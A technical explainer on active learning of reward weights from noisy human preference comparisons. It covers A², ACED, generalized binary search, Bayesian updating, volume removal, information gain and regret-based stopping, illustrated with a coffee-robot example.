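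Let ν be the long-run share of answers that the best candidate gets wrong (the paper calls this η). The goal is to find a candidate whose error rate is at most ν + ε. A² builds on an older algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner for answers without errors, which draws random examples from those on which the survivors disagree and discards every survivor that an answer contradicts. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) calls this about the least one could expect of an active learner: it never asks for an answer that it could work out from earlier ones, but makes no other effort to find informative questions. A² keeps the random questions and changes the condition for discarding:

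1. Find the *disagreement region*, which contains all comparisons on which at least two survivors predict different answers.
2. Draw comparisons at random from this region and ask them. The total number of answers in the round grows from 1 to 4, 13, 40 and so on.
3. After each increase, compute a lower and an upper bound on every survivor's error rate within the region. The k-th set of bounds may fail with probability δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to δ.
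4. Discard every candidate whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
5. When the region contains less than half the probability it had at the start of the round, put the old answers aside and begin a new round in the smaller region.
6. Stop when the probability of the region, times the difference between the smallest upper and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Output the candidate with the smallest upper bound.

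*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version that instead ends by asking a final set of questions and outputting the surviving candidate with the lowest estimated error.

Step 4 applies the bandit rule to error rates instead of payoffs. A² adds a way to use this rule while the questions keep changing. Within a round, all comparisons come from the same distribution, so the usual bounds hold. Between rounds, the distribution changes, and a candidate that does badly on hard questions might still be the best on all questions together, so eliminating it could be a mistake. A² avoids this mistake because the remaining candidates agree on everything outside the region, and so make the same errors there. The candidate with the lowest error rate inside the region therefore also has the lowest error rate overall. As long as all the bounds hold, the best candidate is never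 eliminated.

With probability at least 1 − δ, A² either returns a candidate within ε of the best or runs forever. It does stop when it uses the usual kinds of bound. Balcan and colleagues also prove that it never needs many more answers than a learner that asks only random questions.

Doing without a model of the errors takes many more answers, though. With the 91 coffee candidates, an error rate of 10%, δ = 0.05, comparisons that cut at random, and Hoeffding bounds, A² needs 1,093 answers to halve the region for the first time, assuming the observed error rates equal the true ones. The threshold rule removes half the candidates with about five answers to the question in the middle. Random questions explain little of this difference, since even with them the threshold rule would need only about 20 answers to discard a candidate 22.5° from the truth. The rest comes from bounding every candidate's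 error rate separately, without assuming anything about the errors.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of answers grows with log(1/ε) in two cases. The first is a threshold on a line, as in the coffee example, with ν below ε/16. The second has the same geometry as reward weights. The candidates are all the flat boundaries through the origin in d dimensions, the examples are spread evenly in all directions, and ν is below ε/(16√d). Both cases allow very few wrong answers. For ε = 5%, the best threshold may be wrong on only 0.3% of the answers. Because ε must be below one half, the threshold result requires ν to be below about 3% at any level of precision, so it doesn't cover a person who gets one answer in ten wrong.

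Above that level, the number of answers needed for a threshold is of the order of ν²/ε². At ν = 10%, this factor is 4 for ε = 5% and 100 for ε = 1%. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because Kääriäinen proved a lower bound of the same order for every active learner. The difficulty is that the errors may be concentrated anywhere. Once the disagreement region has shrunk to a probability of about ν, all the false answers could lie inside it, and the answers there need not favour the best candidate by much. This can't happen if the error rate is 10% everywhere, because the true candidate is then right 90% of the time in every region, however small. The threshold rule can therefore reach any precision with so few answers at an error rate where the proof for A² gives no fast rate. Whether a designer can rely on the rule depends on where people make their mistakes.

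Katz-Samuels and colleagues improve on A² with an algorithm called ACED. They object that A² asks equally often about every example in a disagreement region, although some are informative and others nearly useless. They also object that the union bound treats candidates as unrelated when many make almost the same predictions, as in the search with seven cuts. In each round, ACED chooses how often to ask about each example so that the bounds on the differences between candidates are as tight as possible. In round k, it discards every candidate whose estimated error rate is at least 1/2^(k+1) above another's, so the precision doubles each round. ACED can reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to √n compared with A²-type methods, where n is the size of the pool, and never needs more than a logarithmic factor more. The version with this guarantee is too slow to run, but a faster variant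 beat other active learners on four image-classification tasks.

Another approach is to keep no set of surviving candidates. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) present an agnostic learner that works this way, partly because they consider maintaining such a set brittle.

A brief search found no paper that applies bandit successive elimination directly to reward weights. Related methods keep confidence sets of rewards but eliminate other things. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) uses a confidence set of functions to drop actions that others clearly outperform, and *OPRIDE* (2026) uses one to narrow down the policies that might still be optimal. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the name "successive elimination" only for shortening a list of questions. Xie and colleagues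 discard reward parameters and allow for a fixed number of false answers in each batch, but they use votes instead of confidence intervals. ACED seems closest to the bandit algorithm, and since a candidate reward classifies comparisons, applying it to reward weights seems to need little modification.

### When the cuts approach a tie

The last assumption to drop is that the error rate stays below a fixed limit. This fails under the Bradley–Terry model because a question whose cut passes close to the true weights compares two options with nearly equal rewards, so the wrong answer is almost as likely as the right one. Balcan and colleagues call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because they tend to choose questions with unreliable answers.

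In the two-feature example, if the woman's weights are multiplied by five, she answers the three comparisons correctly with probabilities of 86%, 67% and 60%. She gets all three right only 34% of the time, so hard cuts eliminate the true angle in about two out of three attempts after just three questions.

Repeating each question until one answer has a sufficient lead still works, but it soon becomes expensive. Suppose the system continues to halve the surviving set, allows each cut a 1% chance of being wrong, and somehow knows the error rate of each comparison:

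| Cut at | Distance from the true angle | Correct answers | Lead required | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15° | 86% | 3 | 4 |
| 22.5° | 7.5° | 67% | 7 | 21 |
| 33.75° | 3.75° | 60% | 12 | 62 |
| 28.13° | 1.88° | 55% | 25 | 270 |
| 30.94° | 0.94° | 52% | 49 | 1,030 |
| 29.53° | 0.47° | 51% | 98 | 4,170 |

The first three cuts take fewer than 90 answers in total, while all six take more than 5,500. Towards the end, each halving of the distance from the true angle quadruples the number of answers needed. If the correct answer has probability ½ + m and m is small, the required lead is about ln(1/δ)/(4m). The lead grows by 2m per answer on average, so the expected number of answers is about ln(1/δ)/(8m²). If m never falls below a fixed value, each halving takes at most a fixed number of answers, and the total needed to reach distance ε grows with log(1/ε). But near a tie, m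 shrinks in proportion to the distance, so a cut at distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers.

Castro and Nowak analyse both cases for a threshold on a line. They assume that at distance x from the threshold, the probability of the more likely answer exceeds one half by at least c·x^(κ−1). With κ = 1, the probability jumps at the threshold, which gives the logarithmic growth. With κ = 2, it changes in proportion to the distance, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model, and they consider this the most likely case in practice. In that case, locating the threshold to within ε takes about 1/ε² answers, apart from logarithmic factors, but reaching an *excess risk* of ε takes only about 1/ε. The excess risk is the share of answers that the learner predicts wrongly, minus the share that someone who knows the true threshold would predict wrongly.

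Excess risk is easier to reduce because a small error in the angle affects only near-ties, which are hard to predict anyway. In the coffee example, if comparisons cut at random between 0° and 90°, a candidate at 31° mispredicts the woman's answers only about 0.03 percentage points more often than the true candidate at 30°. With a constant error rate of 10%, the difference would be 0.9 points. Choosing questions actively still helps when κ = 2, since random questions need on the order of 1/ε^1.5 answers for the same excess risk, but the advantage is no longer exponential. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* reports that at high noise levels, all problems with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case, unlike when the error rate is bounded.

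What a robot will do determines whether its designer should care about excess risk or the angle itself. If its later choices resemble the questions, an error of one degree only makes it pick the worse of two nearly equal paths. The same error can lose much more reward if those choices involve much larger trades, because the difference in reward grows with the size of the trade.

The required lead is also unknown, because it depends on how close the comparison is to a tie. If the system always uses a lead of four, the value suited to a 10% error rate, it gets the cut at 33.75° wrong 17% of the time and the cut at 29.53° wrong 45% of the time. The mistake at 29.53° matters less, because it leaves the true angle less than half a degree outside the surviving set. An exact tie is the worst case for the proofs, since more answers never help. To handle it, Castro and Nowak run the search three times,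 with a third of the questions each, on grids slightly offset from each other. At most one grid can have a point very close to the true threshold, so the other two searches should agree, and the final answer is one that any two searches agree on. They call this wasteful and say that the basic algorithm appears to work very well without it.

Another approach is to assume that ties don't occur. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* considers a fixed pool of comparisons in which |w·ψ| is always above some positive minimum. It seeks only the correct preference for each pair in the pool, so it doesn't need to determine the exact weights. The error rate then has an upper limit below one half, and the threshold rule applies again, but the limit may be very close to one half. If the smallest |w·ψ| is 0.1, the error rate can reach 47.5%, and with 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the threshold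 rises to 76. At that error rate, discarding a single rival takes around 1,500 disagreements.

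## Is it better to discard candidates or to lower their weight?

The usual alternative to elimination in reward learning is *Bayesian updating*. The system gives every candidate a probability and lowers it when an answer counts against the candidate, but never to zero. Both methods do the same arithmetic until the threshold rule would discard a candidate. After that, only Bayesian updating lets later answers raise the candidate's probability again.

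### Bayesian updating of reward weights

The system starts with a *prior*, a probability p(w) for each candidate before any answer. After an answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probability, called the *posterior*:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w)

The sign ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor p(answer | w), the *likelihood*, comes from a model of the person's errors, such as the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior becomes the prior for the next answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that this update assumes each answer depends only on the current question and the weights. Someone who tries to stay consistent with her earlier answers would violate this assumption.

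In the coffee robot example with the woman's weights multiplied by five, suppose the only candidates are 30° (the truth) and 60°, with equal priors. If she answers the first comparison wrongly, the probability of 30° falls from 50% to 14%. If she then answers the same comparison correctly, it returns to 50%.

### A threshold is a cut-off on the posterior

Now suppose every answer has an error rate of η = 0.2. A candidate that predicted the answer has a likelihood of 0.8 and one that did not has 0.2, so each disagreement shifts the odds between two candidates by 4 to 1. With equal priors, a candidate that has made six more errors than a rival has odds of 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 against it. Six is also the threshold for 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, so threshold elimination at this error rate discards a candidate when the odds against it reach 4,096 to 1. The other thresholds from the previous section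 translate in the same way:

| Error rate | Shift in odds per disagreement | Threshold | Odds when discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 4 | 6,561 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 6 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 30% | 2.33 to 1 | 9 | 2,050 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 19 | 2,217 to 1 |

The cut-off is the same in all four rows: (N − 1)/δ, or 1,980 to 1. The odds in the last column are above this because they move in jumps and a threshold has to be a whole number.

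Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, derive almost the same cut-off, N/δ, for any model of the errors. They also give a version that compares a candidate with its own prior instead of with the leader. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives the simplest statement of this version, which keeps a candidate as long as its prior divided by its posterior is below 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the rule discards a candidate when its probability has fallen to a twentieth of its prior. The true candidate then survives the whole session with probability at least 95%, for any prior that gives every candidate some weight.

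The proof is the same as in the previous section, except that M is now the true candidate's prior probability divided by its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the prior-weighted average likelihood of all candidates divided by the likelihood of the true candidate.

Comparing a candidate's posterior probability with its prior can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the first question splits 100 equally likely candidates in half and the error rate is 10%. When one answer leads by k, the ratio of prior to posterior probability for each candidate on the losing side is (1 + 9^k)/2. A lead of two gives 41, which is above the required 20, while the threshold rule requires a lead of four. The threshold rule is set for 99 separate rivals, but here 50 of them make identical predictions, which the ratio accounts for automatically. If a single candidate is far ahead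 of all the others, the two rules give nearly the same result.

A Bayesian *credible set*, for example the smallest set that holds 95% of the posterior, offers less protection. Kirschner and colleagues stress that such a set does not in general contain the truth 95% of the time, unless the truth was drawn from the prior. If the prior puts 96% on one wrong candidate, the credible set excludes the true one before the first question. The ratio rule cannot exclude any candidate at that point, because every posterior still equals its prior.

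### Noisy generalized binary search

Reweighting also changes how a system can search. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), Nowak studies a finite list of N candidates, each of which predicts one of two answers to every question. His noise-tolerant algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the weight 1/N.
2. For each available question, add up the weights of the candidates that predict each answer. Ask the question for which the two sums are closest.
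3. Multiply the weight of every candidate that predicted the person's answer by 1 − β and the weight of every other candidate by β, where β is an assumed error rate below one half. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Name the heaviest candidate as the current best guess and return to step 2.

Step 2 works poorly when one candidate holds most of the weight. The answer to every question then looks nearly certain, and Nowak explains in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* that learning could become quite slow. He suggests finding two neighbouring questions on which only the leading candidate changes its prediction, and asking one of them at random. If 30° leads in the coffee example, the system cuts at either 29.5° or 30.5°. Every other candidate predicts the same answer to both questions, so if the leader is wrong, exactly one of the two questions separates it from the true candidate.

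Nowak proves that after n answers this modified version names the wrong candidate with probability at most

N·(1 − λ)^n, where λ = ¼·(1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

Here α is the highest error rate of any question. The number of answers needed is therefore on the order of log(N/δ), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The factor of ¼ applies to half-spaces and can be smaller for other kinds of candidate.

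The proof requires the true candidate to be on the list, α to be below one half, and β to be larger than α. Errors must be independent even when the system repeats a question, so asking again has to produce a fresh judgement. Any question must also be reachable from any other in steps that each change the prediction of only one candidate. Nowak calls this condition *1-neighborly* and shows that half-spaces meet it if the system can ask about every point in the space. For reward weights, this means being able to produce every feature difference ψ, which a robot with a limited set of movements may not be able to do. Bradley–Terry answers also violate the limit on α, because their error rate approaches one half as the cuts approach a tie.

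Oddly, if β equals α, λ is zero and the bound guarantees no progress, although setting β = α gives the correct Bayesian update when every question has that error rate. For α = 10%, the bound is tightest at β = 25%, which shifts the odds by only 3 to 1 per disagreement instead of the exact update's 9 to 1. With 90 candidates and δ = 0.05, it then requires 72 answers, about twice the 34 that Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound gives for a threshold on a line. The weakness probably lies more in the proof than in the exact update. Ben Or and Hassidim show in *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search* that a Bayesian algorithm for searching along a line is optimal up to an additive term of order log log n.

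Nowak compares his algorithm with the simpler method of repeating each question a fixed number of times and taking the majority answer. If n₀ questions would be enough without errors, his bound gives ln(n₀/δ)/(½ − α)² repeats of each. In the coffee search n₀ is 7, which gives 31 repeats and 217 answers in total. If the designer doesn't know n₀ in advance, they have to assume the worst case, n₀ = N, and the number of repeats rises to 47. If n₀ is about log N, the total number of answers grows like log N · log(log N/δ) when the designer knows this in advance, and like log N · log(N/δ) otherwise. Nowak conjectures that repetition can't avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

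With 90 candidates, though, the extra logarithm matters less than how loose the bounds are. Repeating each question only until one answer led by three took about 26 answers in the previous section, far fewer than either of Nowak's bounds. An answer with a 10% error rate carries at most 0.53 bits, so any method needs at least about 12 answers on average to find the right candidate with a 1% chance of failure. Reweighting can therefore save at most around half of the 26.

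Splitting the weight evenly may be a bad strategy when Nowak's conditions don't hold. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin et al., 2010) reports that generalized binary search can perform very poorly when observations are noisy, and proposes a different rule that is provably competitive with the best possible one. Nowak suggests a safeguard for cases where no candidate is right or the conditions fail. The system uses a third of its questions for the search and a third for random questions, and takes the best candidate from each. It then uses the last third for random questions on which these two candidates disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. After n answers, the expected error rate of the chosen candidate is at most √(3/n) higher than that of the better of the two, which is 10 percentage points after 300 answers.

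### Recovering from an early error

In the first section, one wrong answer at 45° trapped plain elimination above 45° for good, although the true angle was 30°. Reweighting gets out of the same situation quickly. Suppose the weight starts out evenly spread from 0° to 90°, the system assumes an error rate of 20%, and each question splits the weight in half:

| Answer | Cut at | She says | Weight below 45° afterwards |
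|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | above (wrong) | 20% |
| 2 | 61.9° | below | 32% |
| 3 | 51.3° | below | 51% |
| 4 | 43.9° | below | 80% |

The fifth question cuts at 27.5°, close to the true angle. The error has cost about three answers.

The threshold rule would have kept the true angle too, since at this error rate it discards a candidate only when it is six errors behind a rival. The two methods give different results only when the true candidate falls behind by the full threshold. If the error model is right, this happens with probability at most δ, so being able to recover the candidate helps little. It helps much more if the designer has underestimated the errors. In the earlier example with an assumed error rate of 10% and a real one of 40%, a single rival eliminated the true candidate with probability 20%. Under reweighting, the true candidate would instead face odds of 6,561 to 1.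 It would still gain an average of 0.2 errors on its rival for each question on which they disagree, so it would catch up after about 20 such questions. With Nowak's paired questions about the leader, only half the questions separate the two, so catching up would take about 40 answers. Until then the system would strongly favor the wrong candidate, and no bound covers this case because β is below α.

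A system that discards candidates could also store all the answers and rescore every candidate if something seemed wrong. But as the first section showed, the later answers may show no sign of a problem.

### What deletion saves

Deleting candidates reduces the computation needed to choose later questions. In Nowak's algorithm, this work is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of distinct questions, which itself grows as a power of the number of candidates. With four features, removing half the candidates cuts the work by a factor of 16 or more. Deletion also has a natural stopping point, when one candidate is left or all the remaining candidates would lead to the same behaviour. Reweighting has no such point, so the designer has to decide how much posterior probability is enough.

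Deletion ignores differences among the surviving candidates. With a threshold of six, a candidate five errors behind the leader still counts equally, although at an error rate of 20% the odds against it are 1,024 to 1. A system can avoid this by keeping weights for the survivors and using the ratio rule only to decide which candidates to drop. This seems better whenever the list is short enough to score each candidate individually.

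When the weights are continuous, the candidates cannot all be listed, and the posterior has no simple formula. Bıyık and Sadigh represent it with 1,000 weight vectors, drawn by a Metropolis algorithm that visits each region of the weight space in proportion to its probability. To speed up sampling, they replace the Bradley–Terry likelihood with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) when the person prefers the first behaviour. This assigns a likelihood of 1 both to a candidate under which the two behaviours tie and to one under which the answer was nearly certain. The Bradley–Terry formula would give the second candidate almost twice the likelihood of the first.

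Even when no weight reaches zero, a system that relies on samples can temporarily overlook unlikely candidates. If a region of weights has a posterior probability of 1 in 4,096, then 1,000 independent samples miss it 78% of the time, and the system chooses its next question as if the region did not exist. Later answers can bring the region back, because the system draws new samples from the whole posterior. The name "volume removal" is misleading here, because the volume is total unnormalised probability and the candidates only lose weight.

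Reweighting can start from a prior, which is both an advantage and a risk. Bıyık and colleagues build theirs from demonstrations, in which the person steers the robot herself, so the comparisons only need to refine a rough estimate of the weights. But they also cite evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, in which case a prior built from someone's own driving would favour the wrong weights. If the prior favours a rival by 100 to 1 and the error rate is 20%, then among the comparisons where the two candidates disagree, the true one must match at least four more answers than its rival to move ahead.

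### A system with both treatments

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, delete candidates when they assume answers are free of errors, and use an ensemble of models when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, EARS, learns a reward without running the robot or simulator. First, two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator, and write a small set of features as code, with a likely range for each. EARS then generates hypothetical behaviours by drawing feature values at random from these ranges, and collects comparisons between pairs that differ in at most two features.

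Each error-free answer limits the weights to a half-space, or to its boundary if the labeller rated the two behaviours equal. A *linear program*, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds weights in the surviving set. To score a possible question, EARS computes the smallest and largest values of w·ψ over this set. If they have opposite signs, the surviving weights imply different answers, and the score is the difference between the two values. Otherwise the score is zero.

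For Bradley–Terry answers, EARS trains ten small neural networks and chooses the pair for which their predicted probabilities vary most as the next question. After each answer, it trains all ten networks a little further on the answers so far. It never rules out a candidate. EARS uses the networks only to choose questions, and at the end it fits one set of weights to all the answers by logistic regression.

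The tests covered pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, each with two true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated answers from these rewards and scaled the Bradley–Terry noise so that the average preference probability on a set of real behaviours was 0.9. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real behaviours, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. In the traffic task where the true reward was average speed, the linear program with 1,000 error-free answers and the ensemble with 2,000 noisy ones both scored 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 over three runs. The ensemble scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. Rewards written directly by a language model scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on the first insulin reward, depending on how much information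 about the goal the model was given, but 1.00 on average speed when the description was very detailed.

Both treatments scored 0.90, but each received answers that fitted its own assumption, and the ensemble received twice as many answers, so the scores don't show that the two are equally good. The linear program would probably have done badly on the noisy answers, because they would almost certainly have removed the true weights within a few dozen questions.

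When a language model does the labelling, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the error-free assumption a strong alternative. They take the majority answer from three separate queries for each pair, which removes errors that vary between queries. If the model misreads the description in the same way every time, all three answers agree, and a linear program that relies on them discards the true weights.

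## Which comparison should be asked next, and when can questioning stop?

A system's progress depends on which comparisons it asks, whether it deletes candidates or only lowers their probability. A comparison is useful when the remaining candidates predict different answers to it, since an answer that they all predict removes none of them.

Each comparison divides the surviving candidate weights into those that predict one answer and those that predict the other. An error-free answer removes at least the smaller group. *Halving* means choosing the comparison that splits the set evenly, which makes this guaranteed removal as large as possible. Seven halvings reduce the set to less than 1% of its original size. If the best available comparisons split the set 80 to 20, the same reduction can take 21 answers.

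Finding the even split is easy with two features, where the surviving set is a range of angles with a midpoint. With more features, the set is a many-sided cone whose volume is hard to compute. A system can instead estimate the split by drawing 1,000 weights at random from the set and counting how many have a positive w·ψ. The standard error of the estimated share is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough for choosing a question.

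Several comparisons may split the set equally well but differ in how easy they are to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot whose user might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 m/s. The robot could halve this range by asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, but she can't tell the difference. If she likes whichever speed is closer to her ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 m/s also splits the range at 5 m/s and is much easier to answer.

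### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues extended halving to noisy answers in 2017. Write the answer as I, which is +1 if the person prefers the first behaviour and −1 if she prefers the second. After each answer, the system multiplies every candidate's probability by p(I | w), so the candidate loses a share 1 − p(I | w) of it. *Volume removal* chooses the comparison that achieves

max min{ E[1 − p(+1 | w)], E[1 − p(−1 | w)] }

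where the maximum runs over all comparisons and E is the average over the current distribution of weights. The minimum means that a comparison's score is the amount removed by the less helpful of its two answers. If answers are free of errors, every p is 0 or 1 and volume removal is the same as halving.

The system estimates both averages from sampled weights. Sadigh and colleagues keep the distribution *log-concave*, which means that its logarithm never curves upwards. This rules out separate peaks and makes the distribution easier to sample. Their system constructs each question by searching for two movements that the car could physically perform, instead of picking them from a list. In simulated driving, it approached the true reward faster than either a version that did not choose its questions actively or a version that did not construct them.

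The number of questions needed also has a proven bound. *Asking Easy Questions* explains that the proof relies on *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, meaning that a given question removes less volume the more questions came before it. Choosing the best next question each time therefore can't do much worse than the best overall plan, at least when measured by volume removed.

Volume removed is a poor measure under the Bradley–Terry model. The probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so the two averages in the objective also sum to 1, and comparing two identical behaviours reaches the maximum of ½ even though the answer gives no information. Each answer to that comparison has probability ½ under every candidate, so either answer halves all the candidates' probabilities, and rescaling restores the old distribution.

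*Asking Easy Questions* proves this for questions with K behaviours and an objective that averages over the answers instead of taking the minimum. The maximum is then 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one behaviour reach it. (The printed proof squares each candidate's answer probabilities before averaging, while the objective averages first. The result holds either way.) The paper suggests that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a more informative comparison.

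The early results may have another explanation. Bıyık and Sadigh's simplified likelihood from the previous section, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), is clipped at 1. When two behaviours are identical, ψ is zero, so the likelihood is 1 for both answers and the volume removed is 0, the lowest possible score. Clipping therefore avoids the flaw. *Asking Easy Questions* defines volume removal with the logistic formula, so its experiments may make the method look worse than the clipped version would.

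### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces volume removal with *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable something is. For an answer with two possible outcomes, it ranges from 0 bits if the outcome is certain to 1 bit if both outcomes are equally likely. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, averaged over the candidates. If the two behaviours are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The gain reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the comparison splits the candidates evenly and the person would answer without error whatever her weights are.

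If every comparison had the same error rate, the second term would be constant and information gain would also choose the most even split. The two criteria differ only because some comparisons are harder to answer than others. In the coffee example, suppose the candidates are spread evenly from 0° to 90° and all have a length of five, like the woman's weights multiplied by five. The first comparison below shows two identical behaviours and makes no cut. The other three all cut at 45° and differ only in the size of the trade:

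| Feature difference ψ | Volume removed (logistic) | Volume removed (clipped) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 0% | 0 bits |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 50% | 11% | 0.02 bits |
| (1, −1) | 50% | 41% | 0.57 bits |
| (2, −2) | 50% | 45% | 0.78 bits |

Logistic volume removal gives all four comparisons the same score, and halving gives the last three the same score. Information gain and clipped volume removal both rank the largest trade first.

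*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two methods in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching between obstacles with a robot arm. Each task used 100 randomly drawn true rewards, and the system chose its questions from 500,000 random comparisons. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers with it, especially to the early questions. Some answers were still wrong. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) cite a figure of 87% correct answers for the driving questions.

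An "About Equal" option further reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. An "About Equal" answer counts against candidates far from the cut on either side. When the system ignored these answers, it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With volume removal, they said more often that they couldn't tell the two behaviours apart, significantly so for driving and tossing. At the end of these two tasks, they saw one behaviour optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). Participants had ranked the features beforehand to make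 their answers more consistent, so people without this preparation might make more mistakes.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it teaches

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions. *Asking Easy Questions* instead gives each comparison a cost, which can represent the person's time or how hard the question is to interpret. The system subtracts this cost from the information gain and stops when the result is negative for every comparison. In simulations, this rule ended the session near the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

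The paper presents a proof that this rule is optimal, but the proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. A system that chooses each question after seeing the previous answer can sometimes do better by continuing. Suppose there are two equally common types of people. Type A cares about how high the arm is, type B cares about how upright the cup is, and within each type half want more of it and half want less. The robot can ask three questions:

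- The first, about a third feature, reveals the person's type with 85% reliability. It is worth 0.39 bits.
- The second reveals whether a type A person wants the arm higher or lower, but a type B person answers at random. It is worth 0.5 bits.
- The third does the same for type B and the angle of the cup, and is also worth 0.5 bits.

If every question costs 0.55 bits, a rule that considers only the next question stops immediately, because no first question is worth its cost. But after the first answer, the robot can choose the follow-up for the more likely type, which is then worth 0.85 bits. The two questions together bring 1.24 bits, more than their combined cost of 1.10.

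The paper's guarantee for information gain has the same limitation, because its proof also relies on diminishing returns for a fixed list of questions. Under this guarantee, choosing the best next question each time gathers at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence, using ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 90% of the information, that is 2.3 times as many. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that no theoretical guarantee is known for information gain in adaptive questioning.

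A designer also has to assign a value in bits to a person's time. In the experiments, this value was set with 100 simulated users by finding when the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. A real person's true weights are unknown, so the designer would have to use a value from simulation, which may not suit that person.

### Stopping when the behaviour is settled

Information about the weights is useful only if it can change what the robot does. Suppose that the coffee robot can take just three paths across the table:

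| Path | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Best if the angle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the person | 3 | 0 | 0° to 14.9° |
| Middle | 2.6 | 1.5 | 14.9° to 60° |
| Near the laptop | 0 | 3 | 60° to 90° |

In the original worked example, two answers narrowed the angle to between 22.5° and 45°. The middle path scores highest under every candidate in that range, so the robot could have stopped asking there. Five more answers would have located the angle to within a degree without changing the path.

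Wilde and colleagues choose questions using *regret*, which is how much worse a behaviour is than the best one, according to a given candidate. When behaviours have rewards, they define regret as 1 minus the ratio of the behaviour's reward to the highest possible reward. For a pair of candidates, they add the regret of each candidate's best behaviour under the other candidate. The next question shows the two behaviours for which this sum is largest.

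With the three paths, the candidates at 0° and 90° give the largest sum of regrets. Each one's best path is worth nothing to the other, so each regret is 1. The robot therefore compares the two outer paths, which divides the candidates at 45°. The woman, whose angle is 30°, chooses the path near the person. The largest sum among the survivors is now 0.40, for the candidates at 0° and 45°, so the robot compares the path near the person with the middle path. She chooses the middle path, and all candidates between 14.9° and 45° agree with her choice, so the largest regret is zero after two questions.

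These questions are also easier than the first two in the original example. With the woman's weights multiplied by five, her error rates are 0.4% and 12%, compared with 14% and 33% before. The method does not model how hard a question is, but a large regret means a large difference in reward, and people answer more reliably when the difference is large.

For noisy answers, Wilde and colleagues multiply the summed regret by the posterior probabilities of both candidates. They look for the pair with the highest product among 200 randomly drawn weights, because the exact maximum is hard to find. They assume that each answer has an 85% chance of being correct, whatever the comparison, although their simulated users follow the Bradley–Terry model.

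Wilde and colleagues' algorithm asks a fixed number of questions, but a system can also use regret to decide when to stop. As in the earlier sections, it can keep a confidence set that contains the true weights throughout the session with probability at least 1 − δ. It stops when it has a behaviour whose regret is at most ε under every candidate in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the person then loses at most a share ε of the best possible reward. The score their algorithm uses to choose questions can't replace this check, because an unlikely candidate with a very large regret may have a low score.

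Maximum regret was compared with information gain in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. In the four-feature driving task, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but both methods produced equally good driving. In a version with more features, after ten questions, the median behaviour learned through information gain was still about 5% worse than the best one. With maximum regret, the mean and median losses were close to zero after eight questions.

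In the third task, a mobile robot crosses an environment with 18 areas that the user wants it to seek out or avoid. The task has 19 features, one for each area plus travel time. The two methods learned the weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the best route in almost every run after five questions, while information gain still had a mean loss of about 15% after eight. This supports the view that a system can learn what to do long before it learns the weights.

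| Task | Correct answers with information gain | Correct answers with maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 84% | 94% |
| Driving, more features | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% |

All of these users were simulated, and Wilde and colleagues themselves call for a study with people.

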